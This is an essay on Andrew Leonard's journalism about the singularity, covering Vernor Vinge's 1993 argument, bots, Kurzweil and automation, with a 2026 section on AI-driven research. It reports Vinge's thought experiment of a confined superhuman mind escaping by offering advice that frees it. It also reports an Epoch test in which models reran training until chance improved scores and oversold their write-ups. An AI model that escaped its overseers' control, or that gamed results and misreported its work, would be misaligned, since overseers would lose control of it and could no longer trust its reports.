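# Andrew Leonard on the technological singularity, Vernor Vinge and transhumanist hopes

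## Before 1999: Vinge's singularity and Leonard's book on bots

Andrew Leonard (born 1962) is an American journalist who covered technology and economics for the online magazine Salon from 1995 to 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Andrew Leonard*. Before that he freelanced for publications including Newsweek, Rolling Stone and Wired, according to his Salon author page, *Andrew Leonard*. He turned one of his Wired articles into a book, *Bots: The Origin of New Species* (1997). He later spent six years writing *How the World Works*, a Salon blog with the tagline "A conversation about globalization". His current newsletter, *The Cleaver and the Butterfly*, is mostly about Sichuan food and Chinese legend. He calls himself "a recovering technology journalist" in an author's note reproduced by the newsletter directory Reletter.

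Leonard's main text on the technological singularity is an April 1999 profile of Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who made the idea famous. The singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast and too strange for people to predict. By 1999 Vinge had been writing about it for sixteen years. Leonard had already written a book about bots, programs that run with some independence, such as those that chat, search or delete messages online.

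### Vinge's argument of 1993

*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own essays, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the subject in print. The full statement came ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA symposium while at San Diego State University. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him talking of "some essential singularity" that ever faster technical progress seemed to be bringing on. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of riches that nobody would properly absorb.

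The essay opens with four routes to superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work, but he also wrote that the first three depend on better computer hardware, so the routes are not fully independent.

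Vinge then explains the speed-up. Animals solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection does, because they can test a change only by living or dying by it. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests faster still would outpace us in the same way, and it could also work on designing better minds. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Self-improvement here means that a machine redesigns itself or its successors, and each version is better able to make the next.

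Vinge wrote no equation for the runaway, but simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose the first redesign takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes twenty years, however many generations follow. Now suppose each redesign is so much harder than the last that the better designer still needs ten years for it. Progress then continues at one redesign every ten years, without a runaway. Whether a runaway happens depends on which case is closer to the truth, and Vinge offered little on that question beyond writing that there "seems no reason" why the intervals would not shorten.

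Vinge argued that if people create greater-than-human intelligence by any route, progress will speed up, and that if it speeds up enough, old models of the future will stop working. His forecast of when this would happen is a separate claim, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years.

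How strongly that evidence supports Vinge's forecast depends on how powerful a brain is, and Vinge acknowledged that people disagreed about this. At a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), gives the usual rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. Counting from 1992 at roughly that rate, hardware would make up a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, between 2007 and 2012.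 A factor of ten billion would take about 33 doublings and last until the 2040s or 2050s, well outside Vinge's window. Vinge thought that in such a case hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and there would be no singularity.

He also thought that writing the software for a mind would take false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only once computers were much more powerful than brains. His dates could therefore be wrong even if his argument for runaway improvement was right. If a superintelligence instead arrived on schedule but then improved only slowly, the dates would be right and the argument would be wrong.

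### The dangers, and why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

In the abstract of his NASA paper, Vinge wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He was more careful in the main text, where he listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and added that it may not be the scariest. He asked readers to think of how people treat animals. He wrote that a world run by far greater minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, which might be the nearest thing left to what we now call human. They would serve as components in larger systems, some of them reduced to a single obsessive task.

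The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have nearly two years to plan for every minute that passed for the masters, and would sooner or later offer some helpful advice that happened to set him free. Even this prisoner would have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run fast. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, and Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever produce a human insight.

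Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not work either. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competitors would build the machine without them. For the same reason, he said that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This claim is more about politics than about machines, and Vinge gave very little support for it. A few paragraphs later he softened it, saying that people set the process off and have some freedom over how it starts.

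Vinge expected a milder effect as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment, in which machines eliminate jobs faster than new ones appear, came true.

Vinge had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, raising human ability by linking people closely with computers, would be safer than building a separate artificial mind. He thought it would very likely be easier too, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, decision systems that users can guide as well as consult, and direct links between brain and machine. But he concluded only that these projects "may give us more options". He thought amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch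 might turn out kinder than one descended from millions of years of fighting.

The Internet was also on that list. In the NASA paper, Vinge wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", and he praised the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, for keeping the era's computers running. Both remarks are missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version that the magazine Whole Earth Review printed that winter.

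### Transhumanist hopes

Some readers welcomed this prospect. Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe people can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Bostrom traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley and the outlook to the Enlightenment's faith in reason and science. He also notes that some transhumanists think the singularity is likely, while others expect no sudden break. The singularity's most enthusiastic audience in the 1990s was the Extropians, a mostly American group that had formed around the magazine *Extropy*, founded in 1988, and an email list where members argued about life extension, artificial intelligence and uploading.

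Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind into a computer. The usual proposal is to record the structure of a brain in enough detail that a computer could run a working copy. This assumes that a mind can exist in something other than living tissue, and participants at the 1992 workshop generally accepted that assumption. Better scanning would not settle whether the copy would be the same person.

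In an exchange on the Extropian list in November 1996, one member, signing as Max M, sketched a future in which computers gain autonomy either through conventional AI research or because all the independent processes on the net become conscious through sheer complexity. These are close to the first two of Vinge's four routes. John Blanco-Losada (1996), in *Re: the robot scenario*, replied with a Reuters story he had come across minutes later. The story, about a robot in England that had programmed another in the United States over the Internet, described something far short of a conscious network.

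Vinge had mixed feelings about transhumanist hopes. He saw trouble even in the best future he could imagine, where people become their own successors and can live as long as the universe. A mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person who had wanted to live forever.

### Leonard's bots

Leonard approached the independent processes on the net as a reporter, tracking down the people who wrote them. His book grew out of his Wired article "Bots Are Hot!" and starts with a very broad definition, quoted in LibraryThing's *Bots*: "A bot is a software version of a mechanical robot". The writer Christy Dena recounted the book's history of bots, with long quotations, in *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), on the blog Writer Response Theory. Leonard's "ur-bot" is a program that Fernando Corbató's team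 at MIT wrote in 1963 to scan a computer's files for changes without human supervision. They named it a daemon, after the spirit companion of Socrates, a kind of oracle that offered him insight but not advice. Next comes Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist of 1966, which Leonard calls "Bot erectus", and then Julia, a chatting program that lived in an online text game and inspired many imitators.

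Leonard's biological language is half joking and half serious, and he qualified it. He called the bot family tree "a warped and twisted structure", as different from Darwin's tree of life as a blackberry bush is from a weeping willow. In its review, *Bots* (1997), Kirkus Reviews interpreted the book's Darwinian point as being that a species, human or robotic, improves only through conflict, and found the point well taken. In *Bots the Origin of New Species*, Publishers Weekly praised Leonard for capturing what it called the "hyper-Darwinian nature of the Internet".

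The conflict that Kirkus singled out took place on Usenet. Servers there copied messages to one another around the world, and an author could withdraw a message by sending a second one with an instruction to delete the first. Many servers did not check who had sent the instruction, so anyone could forge one, and a program called a cancelbot could forge thousands. Volunteers had been using cancelbots since the mid-1990s to remove mass advertising. In 1996 somebody used one to delete large numbers of messages about minority groups, especially Jews and Asians. Meanwhile the group soc.culture.russian, which had filled up with off-topic and abusive posts, put a bot in charge of moderation and became usable again. Bots could protect or destroy a discussion, depending on the intention of whoever ran them. "As bots get smarter," Leonard wrote, "the fallout that their deeds generate will only intensify."

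This process resembles evolution in some ways. There is variation, because programmers keep changing the code, and inheritance, because they copy it from one another. There is also selection of a sort, because administrators ban some bots and users abandon others. In *Review:Bots*, a 1999 review on the technology site Slashdot, Stern wrote that natural selection "clearly does not apply". If this means only that people do the selecting, the objection is weak, since people also select dogs and wheat, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. The objection is stronger if it means that bots do not vary blindly, because a programmer whose bot has just lost a fight knows why it lost and writes the next version to win.

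A bot war also differs from Vinge's runaway in who does the designing. In self-improvement, the designer itself improves, so each gain makes the next one easier to reach. In the Usenet fights, the designers were people, and they were no cleverer at the end than at the beginning. Their programs could become more sophisticated for years, but only as fast as somebody was willing to write code. In terms of Vinge's comparison with animals, bots belonged to the human stage, where people try out ideas in their heads, well short of the stage he was worried about. We can learn from bots that software with hardly any intelligence can cause harm on a large scale, but we can learn little from them about what happens when software can do the programming.

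Leonard's evidence that conflict improved the bots consisted of interviews and stories he had gathered as a reporter. Twenty years later, in *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots*, Taha Yasseri (2017) could still present his co-authored study of Wikipedia's bots as the first to examine an ecosystem of Internet bots at scale with hard data.

Kirkus had one objection, that the subtitle, *The Origin of New Species*, may "go a bit far" in suggesting that bots could be an artificial form of intelligence. The subtitle can be read that way, but a species need not be intelligent. Leonard himself is skeptical of AI research in the book. In a passage that Stern quotes, he writes of the field's "sorry record of broken promises" and of expert systems, programs meant to store the knowledge of human specialists, that ended up needing more people than they replaced. He was just as skeptical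 of the older wish behind such machines, the wish for little helpers that would extend our limited abilities. He wrote that the worst one could say about the tiny demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined sorting molecules was that it represented "wishful thinking on a gigantic scale".

Other reviewers were mostly kind. Wikipedia quotes the New York Times calling the book a "playful social history of the internet" and its critic Christopher Lehmann-Haupt calling it "deceptively profound". Stern gave it five out of ten. He admired the research but complained that Leonard's definition of a bot was too broad to be useful, since it could include the monster in Hunt the Wumpus, a cave game from the 1970s. Leonard replied in the comments on 30 April 1999, the same month as his profile of Vinge, and largely agreed. He wrote that deciding what counted as a bot had been the hardest part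 of the book. While researching it, he had asked the editor of the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, whether the Wumpus might qualify, and the reply was so furious that he "almost had an aneurysm".

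## April 1999: Leonard's profile of Vernor Vinge

Leonard's profile of Vinge, *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, appeared in Salon on 5 April 1999, twenty-five days before that exchange. The occasion was Vinge's new novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, and most of the piece is about fiction. Leonard doesn't bring up the singularity until after the halfway point, by which time he has given readers a reason to take Vinge's ideas about the future seriously.

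### Vinge's record as a forecaster

The reason is *True Names*, a 1981 novella in which people with online aliases fight a malign artificial intelligence for control of a worldwide computer network. It came out three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, which usually gets credit for imagining cyberspace. Leonard lists what Vinge got right. The characters meet in online places like the MUDs (multi-user domains, or shared text worlds) that became popular in the late 1980s. They use cryptography to hide their real names from the National Security Agency and from other hackers. They live to log on, as Internet addicts later did. Vinge told Leonard about a friend who found the story "too far out" when it was new and "really too conventional" when she reread it four years later.

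The rogue artificial intelligences and uploading in the story had not become real by 1999, but Leonard wrote that "given Vinge's track record, it should only be a matter of time". The line is partly a joke, and a compliment in a book feature does not have to meet the standard of a forecast, but it is the only reason he gives in his own voice for expecting machine minds, and it is a weak one. Computer networks, cryptography and multiplayer text games all existed in 1981, and Vinge's achievement was to foresee how people would behave once such things were everywhere. That skill doesn't help much in predicting whether anyone can build a mind, or copy one out of a brain, because that depends on technology that did not exist. Leonard also treats any prediction that hasn't come true as merely late, so he would never count one as wrong.

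Vinge's friend thought the story was too strange, but she changed her mind within four years. Strangeness alone is therefore a poor reason to reject his next idea, though her change of mind is not a reason to accept it.

When Jayme Lynn Blaschke later interviewed Vinge for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, she asked whether the singularity owed more to his science fiction or to his mathematics. Vinge answered that his mathematical background gave him no special qualification for reaching such conclusions. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned a computing conference against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended developing several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. The dates he gave in 1993 had themselves come largely from extrapolating trends in computer hardware.

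Vinge thought he had noticed one such symptom in his own work. He told Leonard that when he started writing in the early 1960s, it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years, but now it was very hard to keep up. In the 1993 essay, Vinge had put the lead time at about eighteen months and treated the change as a sign that the singularity was getting closer, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Leonard presents the same complaint as a practical problem for a novelist.

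### Leonard's definition

In Salon, Leonard writes that the singularity "occurs in that moment when computers become intelligent enough to upgrade themselves". He paraphrases Vinge as saying that such computers will have a learning curve that points straight up. Very soon they will be "transcendently intelligent" and will remodel civilization as they please.

This definition keeps self-improvement, which is central to Vinge's argument, along with its speed and the loss of human control. It omits his dates, so a Salon reader would not have learned that Vinge's window for the singularity opened in 2005, only six years after the profile. Of the four routes to the singularity that Vinge listed in 1993, the definition includes only the superhumanly intelligent computer. The network appears near the end of the profile as a separate thought, and biological improvement of the brain doesn't appear.

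Leonard also leaves out unpredictability, which was Vinge's reason for using the word "singularity". In an interview on 26 November 1999 with Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of a society of libertarian science fiction readers, Vinge said the crux of his version was that "either we or something we make" becomes a good deal smarter than we are, "and that gives you the unknowability". Leonard is more definite about the aftermath. He tells readers that the machines will rebuild the world to suit themselves, whereas Vinge presented his own nightmares as analogies.

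A singularity could also happen under one definition but not the other. A program that could improve its own code but remained worse than people at nearly everything else would meet Leonard's definition but not Vinge's. If a brain implant made someone far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, that would meet Vinge's definition, even though no computer had upgraded itself.

The phrase "straight up" does not quite match Vinge's 1993 phrase, "exponential runaway", because an exponential curve never becomes vertical. If a machine's ability doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, and the next doubling still takes two years. For the curve to point straight up, the doublings would have to speed up. Vinge's argument does not need a vertical curve, since in his 2005 talk he described a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and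 steady doubling would be enough to leave people far behind.

### Software complexity and *A Deepness in the Sky*

Leonard writes that the singularity depends, "of course", on the assumption that computers can become intelligent. This is true on his definition but not quite on Vinge's, because biologists might produce superhuman people even if every attempt at a thinking machine failed.

Vinge told Leonard that the "problem of software complexity" was the main obstacle to intelligent computers, though he did not think it was necessarily fatal. Leonard does not explain the problem, but counting the pairs of parts in a program illustrates it. A program with ten parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with a thousand parts has 499,500. Good design prevents most of the interference, but someone has to produce that design, and nobody in 1999 knew how neatly a mind could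 be divided into parts. The problem also affects self-improvement, because a machine that redesigns itself has to handle a program as complicated as itself.

Vinge developed this further in the 2005 talk, in a scenario he called "Legacy Software Forever". He quoted a half-serious rule, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Moore's Law is the regular doubling of computing power, and under this rule each doubling improves software by at most the same fixed amount. Eventually, Vinge thought, poor software would hold back research in physics and materials science, and then hardware would level off too. He offered no data for the rule, but he said that if the scenario were coming true, programs would become more bloated for less and less benefit, and enormous software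 projects would fail.

Vinge gave his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* as an example from fiction, telling Leonard that it shows the universe "if the technological optimists are not right". In the novel, computers cannot advance beyond a certain level, and nobody can solve very large software problems. Vinge added that most people probably believed they already lived in such a universe.

In *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, hal@rain.org (1999), a member of the Extropian email list, described how the limit shapes the novel's world. People live 300 to 500 years at most, nanotechnology remains an unfulfilled dream, and most civilizations go through cycles of boom and collapse. People on Earth have wiped themselves out four times, and the planet had to be resettled from outside. The reviewer called this "a depressingly limited future".

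Leonard doesn't mention these collapses, and someone who read only the profile could easily think the failure of artificial intelligence was the safe outcome. But Vinge told Prometheus that he was "relatively pessimistic" about a humanity that got stuck technologically. In one episode of the novel, educated and reasonable people keep making their economy more efficient until it has so little slack that it collapses. Vinge was unsure whether this would happen to real societies, and said he prayed that it would not.

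The novel is not evidence of whether complexity will really stop programmers, because Vinge fixed the answer in advance. It shares a setting with his earlier novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the galaxy has zones with different limits on thought. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in the Slow Zone, where superhuman minds are impossible, so the optimists are wrong only about their own part of the galaxy. The characters do not know this, and Leonard does not mention it. Vinge told Blaschke that the zones were a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress", and that without some such restriction he found it very hard to write realistic stories about the far future for human readers.

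Vinge left anything like the Internet out of the novel for a different reason. The civilizations of *A Fire Upon the Deep* communicate through something very like Usenet, which he justified by supposing that faster-than-light links might have about the same capacity as the Internet of the 1980s. The World Wide Web took off during the seven years he spent on the new book, which is set about 30,000 years earlier. Giving the earlier age a better network would have looked absurd.

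### The Net as an embryonic superintelligence

Vinge was much more confident about networks than about software. He told Leonard that, barring a disaster, people's view of what networking could do would change as much in the next three to five years as it had in the fourteen years since 1985. This forecast is bold, but nobody could test it because he gave no way to measure a change of view.

Leonard then speculates that the Net "may already be linking humans and machines together into an embryonic super-intelligence". His next sentence begins "Vinge agrees", but it attributes to Vinge only the smaller claim that open-source software, which thousands of programmers write together over the Net and anyone may modify, "offers hope that our collective intelligence may be increasing". Those words are Leonard's paraphrase. In the sentences Leonard quotes, Vinge says that the Net is removing "the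 various frictions that have kept people from collaborating" and that the effect has been extraordinary. Vinge had claimed far more for the Internet in 1993 and might well have accepted Leonard's suggestion, but the profile does not show him doing so.

A large open-source project does not seem to be a superintelligence, even an embryonic one. It can produce an operating system that no single person could write, but people also built cathedrals and telephone networks that no one could have built alone, and few would call the builders a superhuman mind. A thousand programmers supply a great deal of ordinary human thought, but Vinge's own test for strong superhumanity was a difference in kind.

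Leonard could have made a better argument for his suggestion. If the Net lets very large groups work together easily, they may be able to manage programs that no single company could, which would weaken the obstacle Vinge had named a few paragraphs earlier. Programmers also use the Net to write better software for the Net, which creates some feedback. But this feedback loop still runs only as fast as the people in it can work, as it did for the bots in Leonard's book.

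### The adjustments and the hamsters

Leonard himself makes two jokes about the danger. After the computers have remodelled civilization as they please, he writes, "We might need to make a few adjustments." He ends the profile by granting that the Net's effects may not please everyone if they include a superhuman mind that leaves people in "the role of hamsters", then adds, "But that's just the stuff of science fiction. Right?"

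The hamsters are a gentler version of a comparison in Vinge's 1993 essay, since they have somebody to feed them. Vinge wrote there that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also wrote that even an Internet that woke up together with all mankind could look like a nightmare, and cited a novel by Michael Swanwick.

A reader could take this as dismissing the danger. The understatement about adjustments makes the end of human control sound minor, and the reference to hamsters makes it less frightening. Leonard does not ask Vinge how likely the bad outcome is or what anyone could do about it, and he quotes nobody else. He goes straight from the remodelling of civilization back to the novel's plot.

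But the last line works badly as a dismissal, because Leonard has already told his readers that *True Names* now "reads more like a piece of reportage" than like speculation. Calling something the stuff of science fiction is then no reassurance, and "Right?" suggests that he knows it. The ending makes more sense if he meant to leave open the possibility of danger. The line about adjustments is harder to interpret, because someone who fully believed Vinge's forecast could have written it, and so could someone who thought it ridiculous. Leonard doesn't indicate in either line how probable he thought the danger was.

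Vinge gave Prometheus a plainer answer that November. He said the "one great imponderable" was whether hardware would keep improving and whether people would achieve superhuman intelligence. If they did not, then in about seventy years technology enthusiasts' promises would look like "failed dreams". This is much less certain than Leonard's "matter of time". The emphasis also differs from April, when Vinge named software as the main obstacle, although in his 2005 scenario a limit on software eventually stops hardware as well. In the same talk he called the singularity the most likely future that was not a disaster.

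### Self-improvement in 2026

Leonard's definition requires a computer that can upgrade itself. The AI company Anthropic sets a similar but stricter standard in *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company writes, though it already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI.

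The most direct evidence on how much this helps is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data over about eleven weeks, and they also interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material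 had several plausible interpretations.

AI does much worse when it has to do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups oversold what they had done. Newer models that probably knew the human method still did not match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. This was one task, and Owen and Bye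 also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

The two findings are compatible, because METR estimated the pace of a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch left the people out. A later METR test suggests where people are still needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and choosing what is worth studying is rarely such a task.

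Progress would curve straight up only if each gain in ability brought the next one sooner, and a doubled pace alone does not show this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI research back, but that such a shortage could still slow research later. He has moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting runaway progress afterwards. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, which is within the 2005 to 2030 window that Leonard left out of his profile.

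## 2000 to 2026: Kurzweil, robots and who benefits

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built text-scanning machines and music synthesizers, became the singularity's best-known advocate in the years after Leonard's profile. He promised that the coming machines would end most poverty and disease, and perhaps death. In 2013 and 2014 Leonard wrote several Salon articles about promises of technological abundance and who would benefit from them.

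### Kurzweil's singularity

In *The Singularity*, published on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) called the event "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". He thus built into the definition something close to intelligence amplification, which Vinge had hoped might be safer than building a separate artificial mind. *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Williams's review for the magazine Philosophy Now, quotes a second definition from Kurzweil's 2005 book, which describes the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". That wording does not require a mind greater than ours, which Vinge considered the essence of the idea.

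Kurzweil's evidence consists largely of trends. According to a summary of the book on the website Fourmilab, he argues that computing power per dollar grows faster than exponentially, so that about $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain by around 2020. Engineers would copy the brain's structure and have a machine that can pass for a person in conversation by around 2030. Runaway growth in artificial intelligence would follow. Dowd's New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014) gave Kurzweil's target dates as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The first is just inside Vinge's window and the second is fifteen years beyond it. Kurzweil also put sixteen years between the two events, whereas Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived.

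In an earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil promised "20,000 years of progress" in the 21st century, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A figure of that size follows if the pace of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final pace. The first decade then contains 20 years of progress at the old rate, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Counting each decade at its starting pace halves the total. Both calculations treat progress as a single quantity, although nobody has a unit for measuring it.

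Kurzweil also hopes to defeat death. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, describes him telling an audience that people in the room would "absolutely" live for five hundred years if they survived another five. In case he dies before 2029, he plans to leave instructions for robots to scan his frozen body, sort through his belongings and bring back a version of him. He hopes to bring back his father too.

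Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More wrote that, as far as he knew, Vinge had not had his body frozen for later revival, although Vinge knew of the practice and "made his choice".

Kurzweil's promises also conflict with Vinge's reason for choosing the word "singularity", which was that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds appear. If Vinge is right, Kurzweil cannot predict that those minds will cure ageing or share what they produce. Kurzweil can argue that people who have merged with the machines will still want what people want now, but that is a separate claim, which a curve of computing power does not support.

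Leonard has no known article about Kurzweil or other singularitarians, Vinge's death, or the chatbots that spread after 2022, so his opinion of each is unknown.

### Supercomputers and spaceships

Leonard did write about the trend Kurzweil relied on. In June 2013 a Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, became the world's fastest computer, almost twice as fast as the previous record holder. In *That new supercomputer is not your friend* (2013), Leonard wrote in Salon that this was not especially amazing, since supercomputer speeds double about every 14 months. At that rate, speeds increase nearly four hundredfold in ten years.

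The news around it had changed. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much telephone and Internet data the National Security Agency collected, and Leonard's Salon articles from those weeks include "Turnkey totalitarianism" and "Privacy tools are a joke". Leonard expected faster machines to make it easy to identify a stranger by pointing a phone at them and to break encryption that still seemed safe. He wrote that new supercomputers used to make him think of "the inexorable march forward into the science fiction future", but now he thought that "the architecture of surveillance just got more fortified".

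Kurzweil used the same kind of curve to ask when computers would reach the capacity of a brain, while Leonard asked who would buy them. The danger Leonard saw requires only an agency with a budget, not a machine with aims of its own, and in that respect it resembles the cancelbots in his book.

Two months earlier he had written fondly about machine minds in a tribute to the novelist Iain M. Banks, who had just announced that he had terminal cancer. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilization where boredom is a harder problem than mortality, nobody has to earn a living, and sentient spaceships with silly names tend to turn up when things go wrong. In *The spaceship poetry of Iain M. Banks* (2013), Leonard called the ships "awesome, meddlesome, cantankerous and benevolent" and his favourite part of the books. He also noted the paradox that artificial minds are so interesting because they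 seem so human. The article contains no forecast about real machines, but the Culture offers nearly everything Kurzweil promised, and Leonard plainly enjoyed imagining it.

### The distribution argument

Leonard made his fullest case about technology and inequality in *The Internet's greatest disruptive innovation*, which Salon published on 19 July 2013. He began with Sarah Lacy, editor of the technology news site PandoDaily, who had told NPR during a strike on the Bay Area's BART trains that people in tech see life as a meritocracy, almost the opposite of a union. Leonard partly agreed. He wrote that the Internet economy does reward merit, if merit means skilled knowledge work, and that unions move wealth from capital to labour, while Silicon Valley was doing the reverse.

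Technology optimists replied that productivity gains would eventually make everyone rich. Leonard described their imagined future, in which intelligent machines do all the necessary work while people perfect craft beer and create great art. "Maybe! That would be awesome," he wrote. But he countered with a Federal Reserve study of 1996 to 2006, which found that low-income households had no increase in real income and that the incomes of at most the top tenth of households kept up with productivity. He also cited an Associated Press report that more than 1.1 million secretarial jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2010, along with 64% of telephone operator jobs and 46% of travel agent jobs.

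The economist Daron Acemoglu told Leonard that computers had mostly replaced tasks once done by low-skilled and especially middle-skilled workers, so jobs survived at the top and the bottom while the middle shrank. Early industrial machines, by contrast, had ruined skilled artisans but created factory jobs that almost anyone could fill. Leonard also reported Acemoglu's caution that technology was only one cause of inequality, alongside weaker unions, tax changes and globalization.

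He also included people who disagreed with him. Don Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, said that technology had never caused permanent large-scale unemployment and that he saw no reason to worry more now than in 1800 or 1900. Martin Ford, a software developer who had written a book on automation, conceded that earlier alarms had been wrong but thought they had been premature. He argued that no economic law prevents machines from competing with people at everything. The long history Boudreaux cited includes only machines that left people plenty of things they could do better, so it cannot settle what would happen if machines could do everything as Ford described.

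The Forbes columnist Tim Worstall raised a different objection. He said people want to consume, and if machines make everything "cheap as spit", it doesn't matter whether anyone has a job. He is right about workers as a group whenever output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and wage earners get 60% of them. If machines double output while the wage share falls to 30%, wage earners still get 60 units, and the owners' portion rises from 40 to 140. If output triples instead, wage earners get 90 units and are better off despite their smaller share. That doesn't help a travel agent who no longer earns a wage, because even very cheap goods cost something.

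Leonard concluded that the losers would eventually force a political response. "Redistribution will happen," he wrote, and he pictured Karl Marx stroking his beard. This is the weakest step in the article. He had called the political obstacles immense in the previous paragraph, and angry voters do not always want redistribution, or get it when they do.

### Schmidt and the Economist, March 2014

Leonard had little to say about inevitability eight months later in *Yay: Google is also worried about the robots*, published on 7 March 2014. He reported on a panel at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, where Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had said he was "very, very worried" about technology's effect on jobs. Schmidt conceded that the average person had not benefited from global growth. He also said that the technology could not be held back, and that people could get through the change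 with immigration, Internet access, and more education, openness, entrepreneurship and capitalism.

Leonard did not see how more immigration would address the problem, apart from helping growth in general. His larger complaint was that Silicon Valley business leaders would have recommended the same policies even if technology had nothing to do with unemployment or inequality. He wrote that it was "not enough to be 'worried'" and wanted "a more aggressive stance."

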